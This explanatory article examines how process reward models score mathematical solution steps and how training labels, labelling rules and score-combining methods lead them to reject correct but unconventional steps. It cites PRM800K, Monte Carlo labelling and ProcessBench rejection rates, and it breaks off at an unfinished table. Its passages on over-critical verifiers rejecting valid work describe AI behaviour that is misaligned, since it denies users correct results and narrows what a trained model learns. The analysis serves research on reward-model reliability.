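# Process reward models penalizing correct but unconventional solution steps

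## How step-scoring models work and what it means to reject a correct step

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a written solution for correctness or promise. Most PRMs deal with mathematics, where large language models work towards an answer through a chain of intermediate steps. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to decide which partial solution to extend, and to train the language model that writes the solutions, called the policy. Critics worry that a PRM may mark a valid step as an error merely because the step looks unlike its training data. If that happens often, both selection and training will favour familiar mathematics over less familiar mathematics that is equally correct.

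The running example is the problem of finding the least value of x + 1/x for positive x. The answer is 2, at x = 1, and there are at least three ways to prove it. With calculus, one sets the derivative 1 − 1/x² to zero, finds x = 1, and notes that the second derivative 2/x³ is positive. One can also use the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which states that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) for positive a and b. It gives x + 1/x ≥ 2√(x · 1/x) = 2, with equality when x = 1/x. A third way is to write x + 1/x as (√x − 1/√x)² + 2, where the square is never negative and is zero at x = 1. All three proofs are complete, but while the first is routine, the reason for the rewriting in the third isn't obvious until one expands the square.

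### What goes in and what comes out

A PRM takes the problem and the solution up to a given step and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for that step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write this as r_t = σ(f(x, s_1…s_t)), where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the trained network and σ maps its output to the range from 0 to 1. A generative verifier, the other common design, writes out its reasoning about the step and then judges the step. Its score is often the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no". Both designs produce k scores for a solution with k steps.

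An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, learned from whether final answers were right. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) represents an outcome label as a single 1 or 0 that records whether the final answer matches the reference, and process labels as a string of 1s and 0s, one for each step. All three proofs above earn an outcome label of 1. So does a bad solution that tries x = 1, 2 and 3, gets 2, 2.5 and 3.33, and declares 2 the minimum. Process labels can mark that last step as unjustified, but a person or program has to judge every step and can misjudge valid ones.

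*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) distinguishes PRMs, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will eventually reach the right answer. A step can be correct but unlikely to lead to the right answer. For example, rewriting x + 1/x as (x² + 1)/x is valid but may not help a weak solver reach the answer. Yet many PRMs are trained on Monte Carlo labels, which are produced by having a policy continue from a step several times and counting how many attempts reach the right answer. These labels measure how likely the policy is to succeed from that step, not whether the step is correct.

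### From step scores to one solution score

To compare solutions, a developer must combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM scores nine steps of a ten-step solution at 0.98 each and the remaining step, which is valid, at only 0.2. The last column of the table shows the score a rival ten-step solution would need on each step to beat it.

| Rule | Score of the solution | Even step score at which a rival wins |
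|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | above 0.20 |
| Product | about 0.17 | above about 0.84 |
| Mean | about 0.90 | above about 0.90 |

If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, one wrongly rejected step ranks it below almost any other solution, including one with a real mistake that the PRM scored at 0.5. Taking the mean dilutes the low score, but it would dilute the low score of a real error just as much. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists another rule, which uses only the last step's score. This would ignore the rejected step unless its low score carried over to later steps, which may well happen because the PRM scores each step in light of the earlier ones.

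The product of the step scores can be interpreted as the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it. The product also penalizes length. Ten steps scored at 0.98 multiply to 0.82, and thirty multiply to 0.55, so a valid but longer method is at a disadvantage even if the PRM gives every step a high score.

Rules for combining step scores vary. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares four and finds the mean slightly ahead, but adopts the minimum on the principle that a single error invalidates a proof. The choice of rule can affect which solution is selected much more than it affects final-answer accuracy. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) applied two rules to the same step scores for 500 competition problems with 32 candidate solutions each. The product and the geometric mean (the product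 corrected for length) selected different solutions on 216 problems, but their selections had the right answer on 372 and 369 problems respectively. A scoring method could therefore exclude a whole family of valid solutions with little effect on final-answer accuracy, as long as conventional solutions to the same problems were available.

### PRM800K and the case for process supervision

The modern PRM goes back largely to OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues hired people to label the steps of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school arithmetic had found that supervising steps and supervising outcomes led to similar final performance. Lightman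 and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and found a clear difference. Their PRM chose the best of 1,860 candidate solutions for each problem and solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, more than either an outcome reward model or a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which makes them harder to compare fairly. The team therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, using the large PRM instead of human labellers to provide the labels. These models were trained on identical solutions and differed only in the form of supervision, and process supervision again did better.

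Later results are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, reported that none of their first PRMs beat a majority vote among eight candidates on average. By contrast, in *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a policy using a generative PRM's verdicts as the reward. It averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward was for matching the known answer.

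The labelling rules of PRM800K bear directly on unconventional steps. Labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one particular path. That is a sensible precaution, and it suggests that the problem was on the researchers' minds from the start. But the rules also ask for steps that a labeller can check. A step counted as neutral if it was appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and contained only computations that a labeller could verify easily; it counted as positive if it also made progress. Everything else was negative. Read literally, this makes a correct step negative if it leaps too far for easy checking. (The body of the paper describes neutral steps more loosely, as including poor suggestions that are technically valid.)

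Lightman and colleagues tested whether the treatment of neutral steps affected accuracy. Counting them as bad instead of good lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 77.4% under the product rule and raised it from 77.6% to 77.8% under the minimum rule. These changes are small, but with 1,860 candidates per problem, a selector can reject many good solutions and still pick a correct one.

### False rejection and false acceptance

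A verifier makes a false rejection when it marks a correct step or solution as wrong, and a false acceptance when it marks a wrong one as correct. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way and calls a verifier "over-critical" if it rejects too much. In one of the paper's examples, a solution correctly multiplies 4 yards by 5 yards to get the area of a rectangle, but the verifier, a general language model called Qwen3-8B, objects to how the solution read the dimensions off the diagram. The paper describes such cases as superficial matters of style that the verifier inflates into errors of reasoning.

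A PRM outputs scores, so rejecting a step also requires a threshold. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they treated a step as incorrect if the PRM gave more than a 20% probability that it was negative. A valid step with a 25% probability of being negative would be rejected under that rule but accepted under a 50% threshold. Low scores can also do harm without crossing a threshold, by lowering a solution's rank.

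Rates for steps and rates for solutions are easy to confuse. Correct-solution accuracy is the share of fully correct solutions in which a verifier flags no step, and the false rejection rate for solutions is 100% minus that share. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject about 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 45% of correct thirty-step solutions. Independence is a crude assumption, but longer solutions are clearly more likely to be rejected, even if the verifier treats each step the same way.

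The term "false positive" is ambiguous in this literature because "positive" can mean either "this step is correct" or "this step has an error". In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues use it for a false acceptance, meaning a wrong step that gets a high score. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) likewise defines the false positive rate as the probability of a reward given an incorrect response. Rahman and colleagues use the opposite meaning in a prompt for criticizing verifications, where a false positive is a correct step that the verifier has marked incorrect. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) instead defines it as a solution with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues use the phrase for such solutions in one place and for wrong solutions that fool the PRM in another.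 Readers therefore need to check a paper's definition before drawing conclusions from a "high false positive rate".

### Four ways for a step to be unconventional

Here, an unconventional step is a valid step of a kind that is rare in the verifier's training data. People commonly define rarity in four ways, and evidence about one kind of rarity is weak evidence about the others.

Wording is the most superficial way a correct step can be unconventional. "The derivative vanishes at x = 1" and "the curve is momentarily flat where x equals 1" make the same claim by the same method. Most people think of an unconventional step as one that differs in method, such as using calculus rather than completing the square. A verifier's scores could be unaffected by changes in wording but quite sensitive to changes in method.

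Two solutions can use the same method but differ in order or structure. To prove that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for positive x, one writer starts from x + 1/x and finds the square. Another starts from (√x − 1/√x)² ≥ 0 and expands it, so the first step seems unmotivated until the end. At least one training scheme deliberately penalizes unexpected order. Agrawal and colleagues take later steps from a solution and give them to the PRM as negative examples for an earlier point in the same solution, because they come too soon. They acknowledge that such a step may be correct on its own. Their example is writing down the root of a quadratic before the simplifications that lead to it. This is a reasonable way to teach a PRM about missing justification, but it is unfair to a solver who sees the root at once and then checks it by substitution.

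Finally, a step can be unconventional because of the model that wrote it. Every solution in PRM800K came from a single generator, with its own habits of layout, step length and phrasing. A calculus proof from another model may therefore be unconventional to a PRM trained on that dataset, even if no mathematician would find it odd.

In real data, harder problems call for rarer methods and longer solutions, and the solutions often come from stronger models. A PRM's poor performance on hard problems therefore doesn't show that it penalizes unusual methods. A PRM can also be right to reject an unusual proof. Suppose a solution sets out to prove that the minimum of x + 1/x for positive x is 2, but stops after deriving x + 1/x ≥ 2 from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. It has shown that the value never falls below 2, but not that it ever reaches 2, so a verifier is right to flag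 the gap.

### The endorsement argument

The deeper worry about supervising reasoning predates PRM800K. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an essay for the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argued for building AI systems from tasks that humans understand and supervising the reasoning steps directly. Such systems could tackle questions whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, like long-range forecasts, and would have less incentive to game a measure of success. But Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that, by any one metric, one could "almost always do better through end-to-end training". Lightman and colleagues cite the essay and consider it an advantage that process supervision rewards a chain of thought that humans endorse.

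In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a system whose only reward is how good its next proposed step looks to a human auditor. Such a system will not take actions that are good for reasons the auditor cannot follow. His example is move 37 in one of AlphaGo's games of Go. The move was effective, but expert commentators said of AlphaGo's style that a teacher would slap a student's wrist for such moves. Byrnes adds the harder requirement that the auditor be able to pick out the step that actually advances the project from a thousand or a million similar-looking steps, not just confirm that a good step is acceptable.

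Applied to PRMs, the argument is that a policy gets reward only for steps the evaluator endorses, so each round of training makes the valid steps that the evaluator does not recognize rarer. If the next batch of solutions for labelling comes from the same policy, it contains fewer of these steps, and the evaluator has less chance to learn to recognize them. Because no one is checking outcomes, the training signal does not reflect this loss. The policy may never learn a kind of mathematics that it could have learned, and its supervisors may never find out.

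How much a low score reduces a step's probability depends on how far training lets the policy move from its starting point. In the standard formulation that Agrawal and colleagues use, the ideal trained policy multiplies a step's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the step's score and β sets how closely the policy must stay to its starting point. If a valid step scores 0.2 and a conventional alternative scores 0.98, training with β = 1 roughly halves the odds of the valid step against the alternative, while training with β = 0.1 cuts them by a factor of about 2,400. The valid step's probability doesn't fall to zero, but when β is small the policy will almost never choose it in practice.

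This argument may apply only partly to mathematics. Its first premise often fails because many training schemes also reward right answers, and a right answer is evidence for an unusual method. The analogy with Go is also imperfect. A Go move is good or bad because of its consequences, which the auditor may be unable to foresee, but anyone who can expand a square can confirm that x + 1/x equals (√x − 1/√x)² + 2 without knowing why someone would write it. Checking a step can be much easier than thinking of it. In an example that Lightman and colleagues say they cherry-picked, their PRM chose a correct simplification of tan 100° + 4 sin 100° although only 0.1% of the generator's attempts at the problem succeeded. The solution was rare, but each step applied a familiar identity. The argument still applies when individual steps are hard to check, or when the evaluator scores a step's promise as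 well as its validity, because it must then judge how the step could help solve the problem.

Byrnes thinks that thorough, AI-assisted audits would reduce the problem without removing it, and he worries that there may be good answers to his objections. He also allows that present systems may lose no capability, or may even gain some.

### Bad data or a limited judge

A PRM might reject the completed square for two reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

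A process reward model may reject a correct step because of data bias or a capability limit. If the cause is data bias, more varied training solutions or more careful labels will fix the false rejections while the model's size and method stay the same. If the cause is a capability limit, the false rejections remain because the verifier, or whoever labelled its data, cannot establish that the step is valid, and fixing them requires a stronger judge.

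An experiment that changes only the training data can reveal data bias. Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from a large language model that judged each step. The first PRM accepted 41.3% of correct solutions to Olympiad-level problems in the ProcessBench benchmark, and the second accepted 97.1%. The second was also better at locating the error in wrong solutions (24.7% against 12.7%), so greater leniency alone does not explain its higher acceptance rate.

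It is essential to check false acceptances too, because any verifier can eliminate false rejections by accepting everything. Zhou and colleagues made verifiers more or less strict without retraining them, by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. When applied uniformly, this change reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A fall in false rejections is therefore evidence about data or capability only if false acceptances have not risen.

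If a capability limit is the cause, false rejections should persist after the labels are cleaned up, and should fall when a larger model, or one with more time to reason, does the judging. They should also cluster on steps that the verifier cannot work out when prompted directly. In the running example, a simple test is to prompt the verifier to expand (√x − 1/√x)². If it outputs x − 2 + 1/x and still rejects the step, inability is not the explanation. If it fails, extra training on completed squares might still teach it to accept steps of that form, so a further test would be whether it also accepts x + 1/x = (√x − 1/√x)² + 1, which is false.

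Better data and greater model capability are hard to separate when the labeller is the weak point. The judge that repaired the labels for Zhang and colleagues had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the PRM trained on them, so the small model's better data came from a larger model's greater capability. A larger judge may not always be available. Zheng and colleagues warn of a "human ceiling", at which a reward model penalizes valid reasoning because the annotators could not follow it. They argue for this but do not measure it. If they are right, the errors in such a dataset would look like ordinary label noise to the PRM's developer, and relabelling by the same people would not fix them.

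## How training labels mark correct steps as wrong

Annotators can mislabel steps they cannot follow, but many developers don't use annotators. They have a policy continue from each step and check its final answer, or they label every step after a solution's first mistake as wrong. Each practice can give a valid step a negative label, for a different reason.

### Labels from a policy's own attempts

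Monte Carlo labels come in two forms. If c of a policy's K continuations from a step reach the known right answer, the soft label is c/K. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches that answer and 0 if none do. Math-Shepherd, an early dataset of this kind published by Wang and colleagues in 2024, has hard labels for the steps of about 445,000 solutions, with no human annotation.

A hard label rejects a valid step when all K of the policy's attempts from that step fail. If the attempts are independent and each reaches the right answer with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^K. The second column of the table uses K = 8.

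| Policy's chance of success from a valid step | Chance of a wrong hard label | Average soft label | Continuations needed to bring the chance of a wrong hard label below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.10 | 29 |
| 2% | 85% | 0.02 | 149 |

The step is equally valid in all three rows, and only the policy's ability to finish from there changes. Soft labels have the same problem, because a PRM trained on them learns to predict p. It should therefore give the step in the second row a score near 0.1, however many continuations the developer samples.

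Under hard labels, sampling more continuations makes valid steps less likely to be marked wrong, but it takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) used about 23,000 GPU hours to sample eight continuations for each of roughly a million steps. At 149 continuations per step, that would rise to about 430,000 hours. More continuations also make wrong steps more likely to be marked correct. If the policy has a 5% chance of noticing and repairing a mistake in any one continuation, the wrong step gets a positive label 34% of the time with 8 continuations and almost always with 149. A developer who samples enough to protect the rarest valid steps will therefore also accept nearly any mistake that the policy can occasionally repair.

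On a hard problem, p may be low after every step, including the routine ones. An unfamiliar step can also have a high p. In the running example, a policy continuing from x + 1/x = (√x − 1/√x)² + 2 has almost nothing left to do, and if it can't use the square, it can ignore that line and differentiate. The label will probably be right either way. Monte Carlo labels should penalize an unusual method most in the middle of a hard problem, where the policy can neither complete the method nor solve the problem another way. This is an inference from the formula, since the studies that check these labels vary the policy, not the solution method.

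### How well Monte Carlo labels match human ones

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in a test subset of PRM800K. With seven Qwen models as policies, the hard labels agreed with the human ones on between 61.0% and 66.5% of steps. Larger policies did no better. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, while general models with 14 and 32 billion reached 61.0% and 63.1%. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K as a whole are correct according to its labellers, so if the test subset has a similar mix, marking every step correct would have matched the human labels more often than the hard labels did.

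The agreement rates count false rejections and false acceptances together, but a second part of the audit gives a minimum for the false acceptances. Xie and colleagues had another language model read the successful continuations and discount any that reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question. This filter can only change labels from positive to negative, so any gain in agreement comes from removing false acceptances. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, agreement rose by between 1.4 and 7.2 percentage points, depending on the policy, so at least that share of the original labels were false acceptances. After filtering, nearly a third of the labels still disagreed with the human ones, and the audit does not show how many of these were false rejections and how many were false acceptances. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from PRM800K's own rules, which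 make some correct steps negative, rather than from the Monte Carlo method.

False acceptances are also easier to repair. When a continuation reaches the right answer after a wrong step, it usually contains a sentence that corrects the step, and a judge can look for that sentence. A continuation that fails after a valid step contains no such evidence, since the policy may have made its mistake ten lines later. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and instead deal with false rejections during training, by replacing a label with the PRM's own score wherever the two differ by more than a set amount. The retrained PRM did better overall, but this procedure can correct the label on an unusual step only if the PRM has already learned from other examples to score that step highly. If the PRM has learned to reject such steps, its score will be close to the wrong label, and the label won't be replaced.

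The paper's example of a false rejection is less convincing than its audit. In a problem that subtracts 212 from 2121 in base 3, one step converts 212 to base 10 as 18 + 3 + 2 = 23. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step 40.3 out of 100, while two PRMs trained with corrected labels gave it about 90. But converting from base 3 is routine, so the step uses a conventional method. The step as printed also has a 1 where the units digit should be 2, which might justify some doubt. And 40.3 is a trained model's score, so we can't tell from it which label, if any, caused it.

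A companion example shows the opposite error, a high score for a wrong step. The solution looks for the prime factors of 10101 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9. Such labels could well produce this score, because the false statement gets a hard label of 1 if even one continuation in eight factors 481 and reaches the right answer.

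Yang and colleagues tested more directly how much the labels depend on the policy. They labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions twice, once with continuations from a Qwen model and once with continuations from a Llama model they had fine-tuned on the same examples. The two sets of hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions. Where the labels disagree, one must be wrong, because a step cannot be both valid and invalid. Some of the disagreement comes from random sampling rather than the difference between the models. For example, if p is 10% and there are eight continuations, two runs of the same policy will disagree 49% of the time.

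### What OpenAI told its labellers

Human labels depend on what the labeller can check and how the instructions define a good step, not on whether a policy can finish the solution.

OpenAI released *PRM800K* with its instructions for labellers, which use great, okay and bad for the positive, neutral and negative labels (+1, 0 and −1 in the data). Under these instructions, a labeller should need no more than about half a minute to check a step. Labellers had to mark a step bad if they felt they needed pencil and paper to confirm it, on the grounds that the solution had not explained it well enough. They could look up a theorem, but had to mark the step bad if the theorem was too obscure for a quick web search.

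A labeller who gives −1 to a correct step that rests on an obscure theorem has therefore followed the instructions. The resulting PRM's score can mislead a developer who reads it as the probability that a step is correct. The completed square in the running example would probably pass, since many people can expand it in their heads, but a proof of the same bound that cites a little-known inequality might not.

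The rule is reasonable because labellers who cannot check a leap cannot tell whether it is sound, and if they marked all such leaps correct, the PRM would learn to accept unsound ones. A policy can also avoid much of the penalty by writing out the missing lines, though for an obscure theorem it might have to include a proof.

The instructions give labellers more leeway on unusual directions. Labellers could still rate an attempt "great" if it led to a dead end, provided that this was not obvious at once, because OpenAI wanted its models to learn to recover from failed attempts. But they were to rate a suggestion "bad" if it was unreasonable for the problem, and they had to decide for themselves whether an unexpected substitution was clever or unreasonable. The published labels don't show how often correct steps got −1 on such grounds, because they include a rating for each step but no reason.

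How OpenAI chose solutions for labelling may matter as much as the instructions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 95% of the labels in a second phase with ten rounds. In each round they generated many solutions per problem, ranked them with their best PRM so far, gave labellers the wrong-answer solutions that scored highest, and retrained the PRM on the new labels. Only 13.2% of the solutions labelled in this phase ended in a right answer.

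This is an efficient way to find mistakes that the PRM misses. In smaller experiments, the team estimated that a similar method needed 2.6 times less data than choosing solutions at random. But if the PRM wrongly gives a correct solution a low score, labellers are unlikely to see it, because the selection favours wrong answers and high scores. The PRM's error then carries over into the next round. Most of the labelled steps are correct, and unusual valid steps could still enter the data as part of solutions that went wrong later, but these steps also come mainly from solutions that the PRM already scored highly.

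Labellers could give up on a solution if they were stuck, for instance because the problem was taking too long, and OpenAI discarded the labels from unfinished tasks before training. A PRM therefore gets no false negative labels from these solutions, but it also can't learn that their steps were sound.

### Everything after the first mistake

In the second phase, labellers stopped at the first bad step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to keep the cost of labelling down and to simplify the comparison with outcome supervision. Under this rule, both methods give the same information about correct solutions, and process labels add only the location of the first mistake in wrong ones.

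Stopping at the first error can leave many correct steps unlabelled, as in one annotated record that OpenAI published. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ · 5⁴, which is 320,000. The labeller gave this step −1 and stopped, so the remaining 13 steps have no labels. Ten of them correctly work out the prime factorization of 20! without using the false factorization of 200,000. The error matters again only at the end, when the solution compares the two factorizations.

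PRM800K has no labels for those ten steps, so it does not mark them as wrong, but developers often add the missing labels themselves. When Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a step-supervised PRM on PRM800K for comparison, they labelled everything from the first error onwards as incorrect. They argue that later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness "ill-defined". They therefore attach each label to the whole solution so far instead of to one step. The label y_t is 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they do not, so once it is 1, it stays 1 for every later step.

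This rule is consistent if each label describes the solution so far. The label for the fourth step of the 20! solution correctly records that an error has occurred by then, but it becomes a false rejection if someone reads it as a judgment of the fourth step itself. The claim that later steps inherit the error is also too strong, as the ten steps about 20! show. The rule is hardest to defend for solutions that correct themselves, which Jia and colleagues set aside in their main analysis.

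Suppose a solution to the running example gives the derivative of x + 1/x as 1 + 1/x² and concludes that there is no minimum. It then corrects the derivative to 1 − 1/x² and finishes the usual proof. If a developer labels everything after the first mistake as wrong, the correction and the valid proof get negative labels, which train the PRM to reject valid steps. If the developer drops those steps instead, the PRM gets no training on how to score a recovery.

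Yang and colleagues proposed replacing this convention with two rules. Error propagation means that a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Error cessation means that a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. In one of their examples, a solution ranks five runners by speed. Step 5 divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 to 8 repeat or rely on this figure, so they are wrong too. Step 9 finds the mistake and re-ranks the runners, and steps 10 and 11 confirm the result. The new rules accept the last three steps, which the older convention would reject.

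OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did the labelling and was given the reference answer. Human checkers approved 96.3% of its labels, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o, but they saw the model's explanation before deciding, which may have swayed them. Yang and colleagues collected 1.7 million samples this way and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. They then compared it with other PRMs on the steps of 800 solutions to problems from MATH and the 2024 AIME, an American competition.

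| PRM | Correct steps rejected | Accepted steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 19.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2.8% | 63.4% |
| PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K | 3.7% | 64.0% |
| PRM fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd data | 0.6% | 61.3% |
| Released Math-Shepherd PRM | 62.4% | 86.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.9% | 93.6% |

The new PRM had the best F1 score, which combines the two kinds of performance in the table. It scored 0.828, and the runner-up scored 0.768. It rejected far more correct steps than three of its rivals, but beat them on F1 because it accepted fewer wrong steps. The PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K was trained on labels that stop at the first mistake, yet it accepted 96.3% of correct steps, along with many wrong ones. Evidently, training on truncated labels doesn't always produce a PRM that rejects whatever follows an error.

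The two PRMs in the Math-Shepherd rows learned from the same dataset, but one rejected 0.6% of correct steps and the other 62.4%. Much of that gap must come from something other than the labels, such as the underlying model or the details of training. The comparison also favours the new PRM somewhat, because the same model wrote the test solutions and that PRM's training solutions, and o1 helped label both.

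In a more controlled experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on all the steps of a set of solutions and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. When each PRM chose among 64 candidate solutions, the first got 79.2% of the MATH problems right and the second 78.0%. A third PRM, trained on enough truncated solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels, also got 79.2%, so most of the benefit on MATH may have come from having more labels. On the AIME, the first PRM solved 7 of the 30 problems and the third solved 5, too small a difference to be conclusive. The experiment measured only final answers, so it does not show whether labels on recoveries reduce false rejections.

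### Whether a withdrawn guess is an error

Yang and colleagues also tested three existing PRMs on two groups of solutions that all reached the right final answer. In one group, every step was correct. In the other, each solution contained at least one mistake and its later correction. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the first group and 88% of the second as correct. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

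Yang and colleagues treat the lower figures as failures, but every solution in the second group contains a wrong step, and most developers intend a PRM to flag wrong steps. The solutions in the two groups were also not matched to differ only in the mistake and its correction, so differences in length or difficulty may explain part of the drop.

Whether a withdrawn step should be labeled negative depends largely on what it asserts. "Try x = 2, which gives 2.5" contains nothing false, even though the minimum is not at x = 2. "Suppose x + 1/x < 2 for some positive x" is a false supposition, but it is a valid way to start a proof by contradiction. "The minimum is at x = 2" is a false assertion, even if the next line retracts it. Only this last step should be labeled negative, and the line that retracts it should be labeled positive.

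A PRM trained on truncated labels can at least sometimes accept harmless false starts. In an example that Lightman and colleagues chose as a success, the task is to find an odd number t below 23 such that t(t + 2) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23. The solution tries t + 1 = 3, which fails, and then t + 1 = 5, which works but makes t even. It discards that value and arrives at 17. Every step is true as stated, and the PRM accepted them all, including the false starts.

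In real solutions, a model may write "so the answer is Carla" partway through and then go back to check, and a reader cannot always tell whether that was a conclusion or a provisional result. The same ambiguity affects the audit by Xie and colleagues. If the policy makes a mistake and then repairs it, a positive Monte Carlo label on the mistake is a false acceptance only if a repaired mistake still counts as a mistake.

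The answer also depends on what the developer wants the score for. A developer choosing among finished solutions may not mind a mistake that the solution later corrects, but one training a policy may want to discourage the mistake and encourage the correction, which requires separate labels for the two. Even with those labels, the rule for combining step scores can discard the distinction. If a PRM reproduced Yang and colleagues' labels for the runners exactly, steps 5 to 8 would score 0, and the minimum rule would put the solution at the bottom despite its right answer. Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step, which would put it at the top.

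## How often these models reject fully correct solutions

To measure how often a finished PRM rejects correct work, researchers need solutions that people have checked step by step. They can't infer the rate from errors in the training labels, because training can average out some of the noise. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 such solutions, and several later papers have reused the set. Each solution's label gives the first wrong step or records that every step is correct.

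### How ProcessBench works

The problems come from four existing collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (harder problems, many at Olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. At each level, the researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics examined each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers brought in up to two more, and discarded the solution if no three annotators agreed.

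Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right final answer, 18.8% of those from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. They could count a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Correct-solution accuracy uses only the remaining 1,179 solutions, which were fully correct: 193 from GSM8K, 406 from MATH, 339 from OlympiadBench and 241 from Omni-MATH.

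A PRM is scored on the first step it flags as wrong. Any flag in a correct solution counts as a failure. If the solution contains an error, the PRM's first flag must fall on the first wrong step, so the PRM fails if it misses the error or flags an earlier, correct step.

The benchmark's main figure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero. But F1 doesn't show which kind of error a PRM makes. The PRMs Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and EurusPRM-Stage2 have similar F1 scores on OlympiadBench (24.8, 22.9 and 21.2), yet they accept 71.1%, 31.9% and 18.0% of correct solutions.

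F1 can also rise while false rejections barely change. On OlympiadBench, Xie and colleagues' PRM scored an F1 of 20.6 when trained on raw Monte Carlo labels and 44.1 when retrained on corrected labels. Almost all of the gain came from locating more errors. Accuracy on correct solutions rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%, so the retrained PRM still rejected about four in ten of them.

### Acceptance by difficulty

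The table gives correct-solution accuracy for six PRMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The figures for EurusPRM-Stage2 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same test, and the rest come from Zheng and colleagues.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.4% | 90.4% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| PRM fine-tuned on PRM800K | 95.3% | 90.1% | 87.3% | 86.3% |
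| Math-Shepherd | 91.7% | 82.0% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 99.0% | 72.2% | 43.1% | 45.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 82.9% | 69.2% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 44.0% | 35.0% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| *Average steps in a correct solution* | *5.1* | *6.0* | *8.7* | *7.4* |

Three of the six models rejected most of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. All six rejected a larger share of correct solutions there than on GSM8K, with increases ranging from 8 to 56 percentage points. Rejection rates vary widely even among models of the same size, probably because their labels and training methods differ, so no single rate describes PRMs in general.

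These PRMs date from 2024 and early 2025, and verifiers have improved since. Even in 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, prompted as a critic, accepted 95.6% of the same OlympiadBench solutions, so a capable checker could already recognize most of them as correct.

### Longer solutions and badly placed cut-offs

Part of the decline comes from length, since harder problems have longer solutions. If a PRM wrongly flags each correct step with probability q, independently of the others, it accepts a correct solution of n steps with probability A = (1 − q)ⁿ, so q = 1 − A^(1/n). For Skywork-PRM-7B on GSM8K, A is 0.829 and n averages 5.1, so q is about 3.6%. On OlympiadBench, q is 12.3%.

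The next table repeats this for all six PRMs. The fourth column shows how many correct OlympiadBench solutions each PRM would have accepted if it had wrongly flagged steps at the same rate as on GSM8K and only the solution length had changed.

| PRM | False flags per step, GSM8K | False flags per step, OlympiadBench | Acceptance predicted from length alone | Actual acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
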